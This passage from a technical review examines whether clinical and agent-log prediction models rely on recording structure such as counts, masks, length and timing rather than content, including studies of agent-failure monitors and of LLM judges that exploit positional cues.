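The adjusted ratios account for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, type of admission and whether the case was an emergency. Before adjustment, the ratio was lower, with class 4 patients having 3.2 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients. Pregnancy probably explains part of the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted ratios. Patients with a diagnosis related to pregnancy or childbirth made up 19% of the sample and averaged 6.3 days with results, compared with 5.2 for patients with circulatory disease, though many were presumably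 healthy women having routine checks. A total count doesn't distinguish routine checks from tests for heart failure, so it is a better proxy for illness when the model also includes the reason for the visit.

Rusanov and colleagues were mainly concerned that studies often require a minimum amount of data per patient, which selects sicker people. In their sample, 25.2% of patients had no laboratory results in the previous year. A researcher who drops such patients before an ablation loses much of the contrast between sparse and full records, and may underestimate how well a count predicts the outcome in the whole population.

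### Order times against results

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is the largest direct comparison of test orders with test results. It covered all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year between 2005 and 2006, including inpatients, outpatients and emergency cases. It analyzed 272 common laboratory tests one at a time, with three-year survival as the outcome.

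Having an order for a test, regardless of the result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). In a comparison of predictions from single tests, the timing of the orders (the time of day, the day of the week and how often doctors ordered the test) predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%).

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite an example from this work in which patients with a normal white blood cell count measured at an unusual time survived less often, on average, than patients with an abnormal count. A blood sample taken at three in the morning usually means that someone decided not to wait for the routine round, which can be a worse sign than a high reading at a check-up.

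With so many patients, a very weak association can be statistically significant, so the 233 tests give little indication of how strongly an order predicts survival. The 118 tests are better evidence, but each comparison is between the timing of one test and the result of that same test. A single sodium value, for example, is a weak predictor of three-year survival, so it is easy to outperform. The study does not show that the timing of all tests together would predict survival better than all the results together.

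Part of the advantage of timing may also come from separating inpatients from outpatients. A test at 3 a.m. almost always means that the patient was already in hospital or in an emergency department, whereas most outpatients have their blood taken during the day. A mortality model for inpatients couldn't gain anything from that distinction.

### Hospital bills without results

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested a whole model without results, using data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They trained three kinds of model:

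1. The first received demographic data: age, gender, race, marital status and type of insurance.
2. The second also received details of the admission, such as its month, whether it was an emergency and the specialty of the admitting doctor.
3. The third also received every charge on the patient's bill from the first calendar day.

The bills list what the hospital did and used, but contain no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. The third model had an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay. The paper compares these scores with 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86, the best published results from a model with access to full records, including notes and laboratory values.

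For death, the model with charges therefore achieved 87% of the benchmark's advantage over chance. The gap looks larger when measured by errors, because the model ranked 11% of pairs wrongly and the benchmark 5%. Clinicians' actions also don't account for all of the 0.89. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that demographics and admission details captured most of the benchmark's signal, and older patients have a higher risk of death regardless of what doctors order.

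The difference of 0.06 is also a poor estimate of what results and notes add, because the two models used different patients and different amounts of data. The benchmark used 216,221 patients from two hospitals and a full 24 hours of each stay. The charges model used far more patients, but only half an hour of charges for someone who arrived at 11:30 p.m. Such a patient would have few charges however sick they were, so the number of charges is a noisier proxy for illness than it would be over a fixed 24 hours.

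A more basic limit is that each charge identifies a type of event, and the model distinguished 36,089 types. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues print the first-day bill of one heart attack patient, which includes two troponin tests, an echocardiogram, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin, the diuretic furosemide and a room with continuous heart monitoring. A doctor could guess the diagnosis from that list. The experiment shows that a model can predict death fairly well without test results, but not that the number or density of events would be enough. Testing that would require a fourth model, trained only on the number of charges.

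They also found that the meaning of an order depends on its context. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted the outcomes of heart attack patients in 2018 better than the model trained on all admissions. A troponin test suggests a possible heart attack in a general patient, but it is routine for someone already diagnosed with one. In that group, departures from the usual care are more informative. Such a specialised model would be difficult to use in practice, because the researchers selected these patients by a billing category for the whole stay, which a hospital may not know on the first day.

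### The mask by itself

In *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*, Nie, Wu and Kuo (2026) reduced each patient's record to its mask, a grid of ones and zeros where a one means that staff recorded a value. They trained boosted decision trees on these grids and, separately, on the raw data, which contain both the values and the gaps. A third version used four summary statistics for each variable: the average, the standard deviation, and the average and standard deviation of the changes between consecutive measurements.

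| Dataset | Prediction | Mask only | Raw data | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2019 | Sepsis | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.900 |
| PhysioNet 2012 | Death in hospital | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.857 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 0.702 | 0.833 | 0.859 |
| PAMAP2 | Physical activity | 0.085 | 0.857 | 0.976 |

The first three rows give AUROC. PAMAP2 has eight classes, so its row gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over those classes.

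In the sepsis data, the mask alone scores 94.2% and the full record 95.6%, a gap of 1.4 percentage points (the paper's abstract incorrectly gives 1.6). The mask alone also outperformed all ten deep learning models that Nie and colleagues list for this dataset. Those models' published results range from 0.807 to 0.892, under similar but not identical conditions.

Nie and colleagues call the sepsis result an exception and say that missing patterns aren't powerful predictors in the other datasets. The mask is clearly weaker there, but its AUROC of 0.70 for death is still substantial. Although the mask contains no measurements, it achieves more than half of the best model's advantage over chance.

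### Does the mask reveal the length of the stay?

The sepsis result may depend on more than which tests doctors ordered. Boosted trees need inputs of a fixed size, so Nie and colleagues added rows of zeros to the beginning of each mask until it was as long as the longest record. The average record in PhysioNet 2019 has 38 hourly rows and the longest has 336. For a single variable that nurses measure every hour, a grid with room for eight hours would look like this:

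| Record | Mask |
|---|---|
| Three-hour stay | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Six-hour stay | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The model can detect from a one in the third position that the record is at least six hours long. Real masks have more gaps because nurses skip some hours, but staff record vital signs so regularly that the first filled row roughly marks the start of the stay.

Record length probably predicts sepsis because of how the researchers defined the outcome. Entrants in the original competition had to predict the hour when sepsis begins, but Nie and colleagues, following earlier studies, labelled each whole record by whether sepsis occurred at any point. A longer stay gives sepsis more time to develop, and sepsis also keeps patients in hospital longer. The record may also include hours after staff had noticed the problem and ordered more tests, in which case part of the mask would describe the response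 to sepsis and be no use for predicting it in advance.

Two other results fit this explanation. Filling the gaps with straight lines between measurements hid much of the mask but kept the zeros at the start, and the AUROC was still 0.940. The summary statistics also removed the length, and the AUROC fell to 0.900. The AUPRC fell much further, from 0.801 with the raw data to 0.548 with the summary statistics. However, the interpolated data also contain the order of the measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate length.

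The two mortality datasets support the same reading. Both cover only the first two days in intensive care, so their masks still show how many times staff took measurements but contain much less information about the length of the stay. These masks predict much less well, although differences between sepsis and death could also explain that. Training a model on the number of hours alone would show how much of the 0.942 comes from length.

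PAMAP2, a negative control, contains data from motion sensors worn by nine people during eight activities such as walking. The sensors recorded everything at a fixed rate, and researchers later deleted 60% of the values, so the gaps should contain no information about the activity. Using the mask alone, boosted trees had an F1 score of 0.085 and logistic regression 0.146, while random guessing among eight equally common classes would give about 0.125.

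The training procedure therefore doesn't produce accurate predictions from arbitrary gaps, which makes the results from the hospital datasets more credible. But every PAMAP2 recording has 600 time steps and needs no padding, so the control can't show whether padding helped the model in the sepsis data.

### Counting diagnoses and prescriptions

Many clinical models deliberately use counts of each type of event, and these counts compare well with far more complex methods. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compares three approaches on EHRSHOT, a public set of patient records from Stanford. The first counts how often each of 388 categories of diagnosis or drug appears in the past year and how often before that. The second is CLMBR, a transformer pretrained on sequences of medical events. In the third, one language model summarizes the patient's history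 and a second model makes a prediction from the summary.

The evaluation covered eight outcomes, using each patient's earliest eligible visit. The counts had the highest AUROC for five outcomes and the language models for three. The counts outperformed CLMBR on every outcome except lupus. Their largest lead was for pancreatic cancer, at 0.917 against 0.859 for CLMBR and 0.861 for the language models. The language models had their largest lead for lupus, at 0.837 against 0.704 for the counts, but lupus was the rarest outcome, affecting 2.6% of patients. Some other leads were negligible, such as 0.8440 against 0.8436 for transfer to intensive care.

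These results show that a model can discard nearly all information about order and timing and still match one that processes the whole sequence, but not that it can do without clinical content. Gao and colleagues calculated which features contributed most to predicting each outcome. For heart attacks, the top features were ischaemic heart disease and prescriptions for beta blockers. For pancreatic cancer, they were diseases of the liver, bile ducts and digestive system. The top features for long hospital stays also included frequent contact with health services, which is closer to a structural variable.

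Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, report a similar result on 15 EHRSHOT tasks. A count-based model had an average AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.769 both for CLMBR and for a language model that converts the record into a vector. But the counts also included numerical test results, so this model is even further from a test of structure alone. On UK Biobank, a British research cohort, the count-based model scored lowest of the three, with 0.708 compared with 0.736 for CLMBR and 0.751 for the language model.

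Hegselmann and colleagues also removed one category of information at a time from the language model's input text. Removing diagnoses, medications, procedures or laboratory tests made little difference overall, although laboratory results were critical for predicting later laboratory results. Each of these four categories predicted about equally well on its own, so each could largely replace the others.

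### Controls in a cancer study

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) directly measured the contribution of recording patterns. They trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients in Munich with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma (a blood cancer). The model uses 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 diagnoses a patient will newly receive within 720 days.

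To hide the doctors' choices from the prediction model, they used only 39 routine measurements, averaged repeated tests from the same day, and filled every gap with an estimate from a second model. They also gave the prediction model a mask that marked every value as present. By their account, the prediction model could still detect how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were, but not which tests the doctors had ordered.

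A routine test is also weaker evidence of what the doctor suspected than a specialised one. Laboratories measure sodium as part of a standard panel, so a sodium value usually means that someone ordered the panel, whether or not they suspected a sodium problem.

The study includes two controls for the remaining structure. In the first, a model given only counts and the time span of the measurements had an average AUROC of 0.649 across the diagnoses, compared with 0.734 for the full model. In the second, the AUROC fell to 0.57 when the researchers kept the trained model but scrambled which measurement went into which input, so that a haemoglobin value might go into the creatinine input.

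Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the model's performance rests on the identity and values of the measurements rather than on ordering, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The values do help, since the full model's 0.734 is well above the simpler model's 0.649. But the simpler model still reached 64% of the full model's advantage over chance, so a good part of the predictable risk can be predicted without any values. The 64% probably overstates the role of structure, because the models with restricted inputs also received age and sex. Sex partly indicates the type of cancer, and the two cancers lead to different complications.

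The scrambling test shows that the trained model relies on the right values being in the right places. It doesn't measure how much the model uses the counts, because scrambling leaves them unchanged. The model's score of 0.57 on scrambled records is lower than the 0.649 achievable from counts and span, so the model failed to use information that was still in its input. It may never have learned to use the counts, or the nonsensical values may have outweighed them, as in other frozen-model tests with impossible records.

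Retraining gives clearer evidence about the mask. When the researchers trained the model without the step that fills in missing values, its median AUROC on the Munich patients changed by only 0.001, so knowing which routine tests were missing apparently added almost nothing to the values. But the filled-in version may not have hidden the gaps completely. In the image benchmarks, a small network could recognise filled-in pixels, and a similar check would show whether a model can tell estimated laboratory values from measured ones.

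The researchers also tried to account for tests that doctors order because they already suspect the diagnosis, by excluding cases in which the diagnosis appeared within 90 days of the last measurement. The AUROC for death hardly changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, while the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Some of that fall may come from losing patients with repeated infections, but the remaining accuracy can't come from tests in the final days before a diagnosis.

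### When doctors change their habits

Predicting from test orders can still be legitimate. If the aim is accuracy and the hospital's practices stay the same, ignoring the mask discards useful information. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, note that in that case the best possible predictions need only the observed values and the mask, not estimates of the missing values. Lübberstedt and colleagues also treat the availability and timing of tests as part of the signal.

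Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that administrators could use models that learn from clinicians' actions to estimate how ill the current inpatients are and plan staffing. A hospital could also compare such a model with one that works directly from a scan. If the first predicts low risk and the second predicts high risk, someone should review the case, because either the doctors have missed something or the scan model is wrong.

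The objection is that the link between orders and illness depends on ordering habits, which differ between hospitals and change over time. Nakas and colleagues observe that laboratory requests vary between specialties, clinics and individual doctors, and that doctors seldom follow the published recommendations. An invented example shows how this can affect a model. Two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate. The first orders a lactate test mainly for patients who look ill, and the second orders it much more freely.

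| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate and have the test | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other patients who have the test | 90 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Risk among patients with the test | 47% | 15% |
| AUROC of having the test | 0.85 | 0.675 |

Patients at the two hospitals are equally ill. A model trained on data from the first hospital would give every tested patient at the second a risk of 47%, about three times too high, and would also rank patients less accurately.

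A model can also change the doctors' ordering habits it learned from. If it flags a patient as high risk because of an earlier order, the doctor may order more tests to find out why. Once recorded, those orders can raise the predicted risk again. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that such responses would make new data differ from the model's training data.

There is less direct evidence for the size of this problem than for the predictive power of orders. The cancer model's average AUROC fell from 0.734 in Munich to 0.626 and 0.618 in two American datasets, but Lübberstedt and colleagues point to differences in diagnostic coding and in the patients, which they can't separate from other causes. The sepsis data would allow a cleaner test because they come from two hospital systems, which Nie and colleagues pooled. Training the mask-only model on one system and testing it on the other would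 show how much of the 0.942 remains in a different hospital system.

Sometimes a model can use the reason for an order instead of the order itself. Stempfle and colleagues train models to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[L(Y, h(X))] + \alpha\,\rho(h)$$

where the first term is the prediction error of the model *h*, ρ(*h*) is the share of patients for whom it needs a value that is missing, and α sets how strongly to avoid that. In their example, an ordinary decision tree diagnoses cognitive impairment by first checking a brain scan, which 77% of patients never had. Its AUROC is 0.74. The alternative tree starts with a short memory and thinking test and checks the scan only for patients who score badly. It never needs a missing value, and its AUROC is 0.73.

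Patients without a scan mostly had no signs of impairment, so the first tree can use a missing scan as a favorable sign. The second tree gets much the same information from the test score, which would still mean the same thing if the clinic began scanning everyone. Stempfle and colleagues designed the method mainly to make predictions easier to interpret, and they assume that recording patterns stay the same, so how well it works after such a change has yet to be tested.

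## Logs of software and AI agents: predicting from counts, length and position

A program writes a line to its log when it reaches a logging statement that a developer placed in the code, so the lines that appear depend on the path the program takes. A line usually combines fixed text, called the template, with parameters that vary. In "Failed to write block 4871 after 3 attempts", the two numbers are parameters and the rest is the template.

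Researchers train models on these logs to detect anomalies such as crashes and failed writes. Most keep the template of each log message and discard its parameters, which is like keeping the names of laboratory tests and deleting the results.

### Which messages appear in a log

Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, built a transformer to test which kinds of information a detector needs. They gave it different combinations of the messages' wording, their order and the time between them, and compared the results on four public datasets. Which messages occurred mattered most, while order and timing had no significant effect.

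Event occurrence here means the number of times each type of event occurs. Researchers usually record it in a message count vector, which has one entry for each template. A single "Failed to write block" message may be enough to identify an anomaly. The study therefore shows that a detector can do without order and timing on these datasets, but not that the total number of lines would be enough.

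In an invented example, a healthy file transfer logs four messages, one second apart: receive, write, write, confirm.

| Fault | Messages in the log | Simplest record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retries | Receive, nine writes, confirm | Total count |
| Failed write | Receive, write, write failed, confirm | Typed counts |
| Confirmation before the data arrive | Receive, confirm, write, write | Order |
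| Stalled disk | The usual four, with a gap of 90 seconds | Timing |

A model given the count of each event type could detect the retries and the failed write, but not the early confirmation or the stalled disk. Wu and colleagues take their results as a sign that the public datasets are simple, and call for new ones with other types of anomaly. Order and timing may seem useless only because these datasets contain few faults that can't be detected without them.

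Typed counts are still in use. *ContraLog* (2026) uses them for two of its baselines, and *AnomalyGen* (2026) describes count-based methods as efficient but weak on complex sequential patterns.

How researchers divide a log partly determines whether the total count can predict anything. Some logs have an identifier, such as a data block number, that researchers can use to group lines into sequences, and these differ in length. Other logs have none, so researchers divide them into windows. If every window has 100 lines, the total count is always 100 and can't predict anything. When windows cover five minutes each, the count shows how busy the system was, which may well be related to faults.

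Whether a detector can use event counts also depends on how the dataset is labeled. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) points out that some datasets label whole sequences and others label single lines. A detector that represents each line by its event ID has many IDs to use in a sequence but only one for a single line, which leaves nothing to count.

### Timing without content

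Timing can be much more informative in other kinds of record. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) predicts the outcome of business deals from proprietary data on recorded conversations. (This is Zhelun Wu, not the Xingfang Wu of the log study.) One of its models contains a small neural network that processes the cadence of a deal, which is the rhythm of its conversations without their content. The table gives the AUPRC for predicting a successful deal.

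| Input | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.185 |
| Five summary features of cadence | 0.505 |
| Hand-crafted features, including signals that a language model extracted from the conversations | 0.805 |
| Cadence, processed as a sequence | 0.833 |
| Cadence as a sequence plus the hand-crafted features | 0.921 |

The cadence model outperformed the model with hand-crafted features without using anything that anyone said. Wu calls the comparison only suggestive because the models had different architectures and different numbers of features, 69 for the cadence model and 18 for the other. The list of hand-crafted features contains only 17, and Wu had not resolved the discrepancy.

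Two of the hand-crafted features may also reveal the outcome. One is a field that staff update as a deal approaches its end, and the other is the language model's judgement of why the deal ended as it did. The cadence model used neither, so this leak can't explain its lead. But it could explain some of the rise from 0.833 to 0.921, so that rise may overstate what the content adds.

Deals with more conversations are also usually closer to their end. The AUPRC rose from 0.795 for deals with one or two conversations to 0.940 for those with thirteen or more, but Wu can't tell whether the longer sequence helped the model or the outcome was more obvious by then.

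### Dropping the count column

Deleting the event-count column often fails to test whether a model is only counting events, because any feature summed over events also grows with their number. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) predicted the outcomes of 7,525 conversations with an AUROC of 0.991. Removing the number of turns left the AUROC at 0.991 because the model used path length, a sum over turns, instead. With only the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that were long enough, the AUROC was 0.653 to 0.700.

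Logs of language models contain many such sums. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) trains boosted trees to predict whether a team of language models will answer a question correctly. Most of the 245 features measure entropy, which is high when a model is unsure of the next token. The paper ranks the features with SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, and rank 1 is the most important.

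When the inputs included the entropy of the underlying model working alone, the total number of tokens was the top feature for Llama models, scoring 1.0, while the underlying model's total entropy scored about 0.72. For Qwen models, the number of tokens in the answer scored about 0.58 and entropy about 0.36.

Total entropy adds up the entropy of every token, so it doesn't distinguish a long, confident answer from a short, uncertain one. An answer of 400 tokens with an average entropy of 0.2 has a total of 80, and so does an answer of 40 tokens with an average of 2. If the researchers had removed the token counts, some of the importance assigned to them would probably have shifted to total entropy.

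Their separate causal analysis gives better evidence that uncertainty itself matters. It identifies the underlying model's average entropy per token as a direct cause of wrong answers, and an average doesn't automatically grow with length. It also identifies the highest entropy of any token in the answer, but this is weaker evidence because a longer answer has more chances to include one very uncertain token.

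Longer output was associated with wrong answers in these rankings. On the hardest mathematics problems, however, the strongest predictor was the time the team spent reasoning in the first round, and more time was associated with correct answers.

### Long runs and failed runs

The relationship between length and outcome can also change direction in the logs of AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. A run is one attempt at a task.

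*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. Earlier studies had found that failed runs are longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção checked this in two ways. The second used only the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

| Held fixed | Runs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its failed and solved runs on different tasks | Failed runs are longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9% |
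| The task | Failed and solved runs by different agents | Solved runs are longer on 263 of the 416 tasks, and average 44.0 steps against 39.6 |

An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how both results can be true.

| Task | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, solved | 20 steps, solved |
| Medium | 45 steps, solved | 35 steps, failed |
| Hard | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

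Each agent's failed runs are longer than its solved runs because hard tasks take more steps and the agent is more likely to fail them. But on the medium task, the only one where the agents' outcomes differ, the solved run is longer because the careful agent takes more steps and is also better.

Across all six runs, a predictor that scores longer runs as more likely to fail ranks eight of the nine pairs of failed and solved runs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89. It misranks the one pair from the medium task.

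Newer benchmarks fit this pattern. *WorldBench* (2026) groups each model's runs by length across different tasks and finds that, for all nine models, success generally falls as runs get longer. *DeployBench* (2026) instead compares averages between models and finds that longer runs don't mean more success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 58.7 and 57.8 steps per task but did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 44.5.

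*DeployBench* also shows that length depends on what the researcher counts as one event. Grok-4.20 issued 10.4 commands per task, but these chained together 115.3 smaller commands.

Two runs of nearly the same length can also be very different. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that took 37 and 36 actions on the same one-line bug. The first made a single edit, ran several checks and solved the task. The second edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

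Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, measured how much such patterns improve on predictions from length alone. They converted each run into a sequence of activities, such as search, edit and execute, and mapped which activity followed which. Their features included how surprising a run's transitions were, how often it returned to each activity, and how many errors occurred there. On runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.659, and the structural features reached 0.790.

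This result shows that failure predictors can measure more than length, although length alone achieves more than half of the advantage over chance. The order of events doesn't necessarily explain the rest, because how often a run returns to each activity is close to a count of events by type, and error rates are closer to content.

Other comparisons by Cho and colleagues suggest that the map itself adds less. A model that used length, entropy and the activities in each run, but not their order, scored 0.720, compared with 0.799 for the features from the map. The researchers also compared the features from the map with a broad selection of ordinary sequence features, using the same kind of classifier for both. The features from the map scored 0.813 and the ordinary features 0.793.

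### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Cho and colleagues' scores all compare runs on different tasks, so they may partly reflect which tasks are hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção could hold either the agent or the task fixed but not both, because they had only one run by each agent on each task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which the same model attempts the same task several times.

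The usual score, pooled AUROC, compares every failed run with every successful run in a dataset. Let *w* be the share of these pairs in which both runs come from the same model and the same task. The pooled score is then a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

A_within, the within-task AUROC, covers only the pairs with the same model and task. A_cross covers all the others.

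In the researchers' example, one agent attempted two bug-fixing tasks ten times each. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A predictor that uses no information from the run itself gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Number of pairs | Ranking |
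|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

Of the 100 pairs, 18 are same-task pairs, which are all tied, and the predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC is 0.500 within each task and (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900 when pooled. The formula gives the same pooled value, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.900.

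In a larger benchmark with 250 easy and 250 hard tasks like these, the share of same-task pairs would fall from 18% to 0.07%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost exactly this share in a real dataset of 500 tasks with ten attempts at each. If a predictor improved from chance to perfect on that dataset's same-task pairs and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

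They then trained predictors on the early part of each of 80,036 SWE-agent runs with three Llama models. The features include message lengths, errors, repetition and the words in the log. The predictor in the last row of the table uses only the model's failure rate on the task and no data from the run.

| What the predictor receives | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
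| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor that uses no data from the run has by far the best pooled score, 0.945, but it cannot be used to predict which attempt at a task will fail. It also requires the results of repeated attempts, which a developer often won't have. A predictor that used only the bug report's text and the software project's name, again with no data from the run, scored only 0.598.

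In a dataset that covers ten domains, the domain and a difficulty rating from the benchmark's creators gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.732 to 0.752 for predictors that processed the early part of the run. Within tasks, the early-run predictors scored between 0.498 and 0.542.

For the dataset with 500 tasks, the researchers built a predictor from three measures of how long the run had been so far. Its pooled AUROC was 0.029 to 0.093 higher than that of the best predictor using the model's internal activations, but its AUROC within tasks was 0.502 to 0.503, which is practically chance. The length of the run so far helped predict which tasks were hard, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

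Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt Cho and colleagues' predictor, and their version reached 0.806 on complete runs, close to the original 0.799. After one turn, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507. These early scores don't show how much of the 0.790 for complete runs reflects task difficulty.

They found another way length gets into such tests. Cho and colleagues had tested early prediction on fractions of a run, such as the first quarter. The first quarter of an 80-step run has 20 steps and the first quarter of a 20-step run has five, so the number of visible steps reveals the run's final length. A monitor can't know that length while the agent is still working.

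The rebuilt predictor had an AUROC of 0.630 when given the first quarter of the run, but only 0.566 when given a fixed number of turns containing about as much data. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

There is still some information about individual runs. In the table above, the within-task AUROC rises with the number of turns, and it rose the same way when the researchers followed one fixed set of long runs. The signal was stronger for weaker models. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

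*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) also compares attempts by the same model at the same task, using 515 model-task combinations that had both successes and failures. Attempts were more likely to succeed when their tool calls stayed close to the usual successful path. The pattern of events can therefore predict success even when task difficulty is held constant.

A high pooled AUROC is still useful for deciding which tasks to spend computing power on. In one simulation using recorded runs and a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took them in order. Deciding whether to stop a run early requires a good within-task score. The researchers estimated that early stopping would begin to help at a score of about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

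### Finding the faulty step

Researchers also use logs for failure attribution, in which a language model judge reads the log of a failed run and names the faulty step or agent. The judge often has to compare steps. For example, if an agent states that a book is ready to be placed, the judge can tell that the statement is wrong only from an earlier step showing that the book wasn't there.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examine whether judges can score well without such comparisons, by using cues that happen to indicate the right answer. They propose four tests:

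1. **Input restriction** gives a simple predictor only part of the log, such as the positions of the steps or the text of one step at a time. If it finds the faulty step, that part of the log contains a cue.
2. **Cue following** moves or rewords the cue and leaves the error where it is. If a judge's answers change or its accuracy drops, it was relying on the cue.
3. **Residual accuracy** is the judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong.
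4. **Aggregation** recalculates the scores with a different mix of failures or a different metric, to check whether the ranking of methods changes.

Their most striking example comes from Who&When Pro, a benchmark that introduces errors into agents' runs by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. For ALFAgent, which plays text games, the continued steps contain no written reasoning. In 310 of its 311 runs, the reasoning stops at the faulty step.

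A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content, therefore finds the faulty step 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8% of the runs.

To find out whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error, so that the reasoning continued to the last step, step 30. They tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 without further training. They also trained two smaller models twice each on the benchmark's answers and tested them on tasks not used in training.

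| Judge | Accuracy on the original runs | Points lost when the reasoning continues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% to 100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7% to 100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the judges without this training lost at most 9. Some loss is normal, because the added text gives a judge more places to go wrong. A classifier that scores each step separately, and so can't detect where the reasoning stops, also lost 9.0 points. Qwen3-8B lost 4.5 before its fine-tuning. The added text alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

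At most 8.4% of the answers that the fine-tuned judges had given at the old stopping point moved to step 30, where the reasoning now ended. Most of the wrong answers fell elsewhere after the error, usually towards the end of the run. If Xu and Gao had counted only the answers that moved with the cue, they would have missed how much these judges depended on the cue.

Adding one generic sentence to each empty step separated the two groups of judges less clearly, and the smaller models' losses varied widely between training runs. The experiment also covered only one agent and one way of inserting errors. Even so, a loss of more than 97 points in both versions of the smallest model is hard to explain in any other way.

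ALFAgent's runs contain a second cue, which is in the wording rather than the structure. The classifier that scores each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 runs. It also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, whose reasoning almost always continues to the end. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the faulty steps contain traces of the inserted instruction or just state the mistake plainly.

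Position was a strong cue in runs by agents that analyze video. Always guessing that the error was in the final step was correct 63.3% of the time, averaged over two such agents, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. For one of the agents, GPT-4.1 was less accurate overall than this guess, despite a seemingly good residual accuracy of 60%. It found 27 of the 45 errors that the guess missed, but missed 39 that the guess found.

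In a second benchmark, AFTraj, 108 of the 163 failures are inserted errors and 55 are mistakes that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that uses only the words of the current turn each found 82 of the 163 failures, but mostly different ones.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

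The tie depends on the proportion of inserted to natural errors. The classifier leads GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on inserted errors and trails it by 34.5 on natural ones, so the two methods are level when 34.5/(17.6 + 34.5), or about 66%, of the errors are inserted, which is the share in the benchmark. With a larger share of natural errors, GPT-4.1 would be ahead. The type of task may explain part of the difference between inserted and natural errors, because all the coding failures in AFTraj are inserted.

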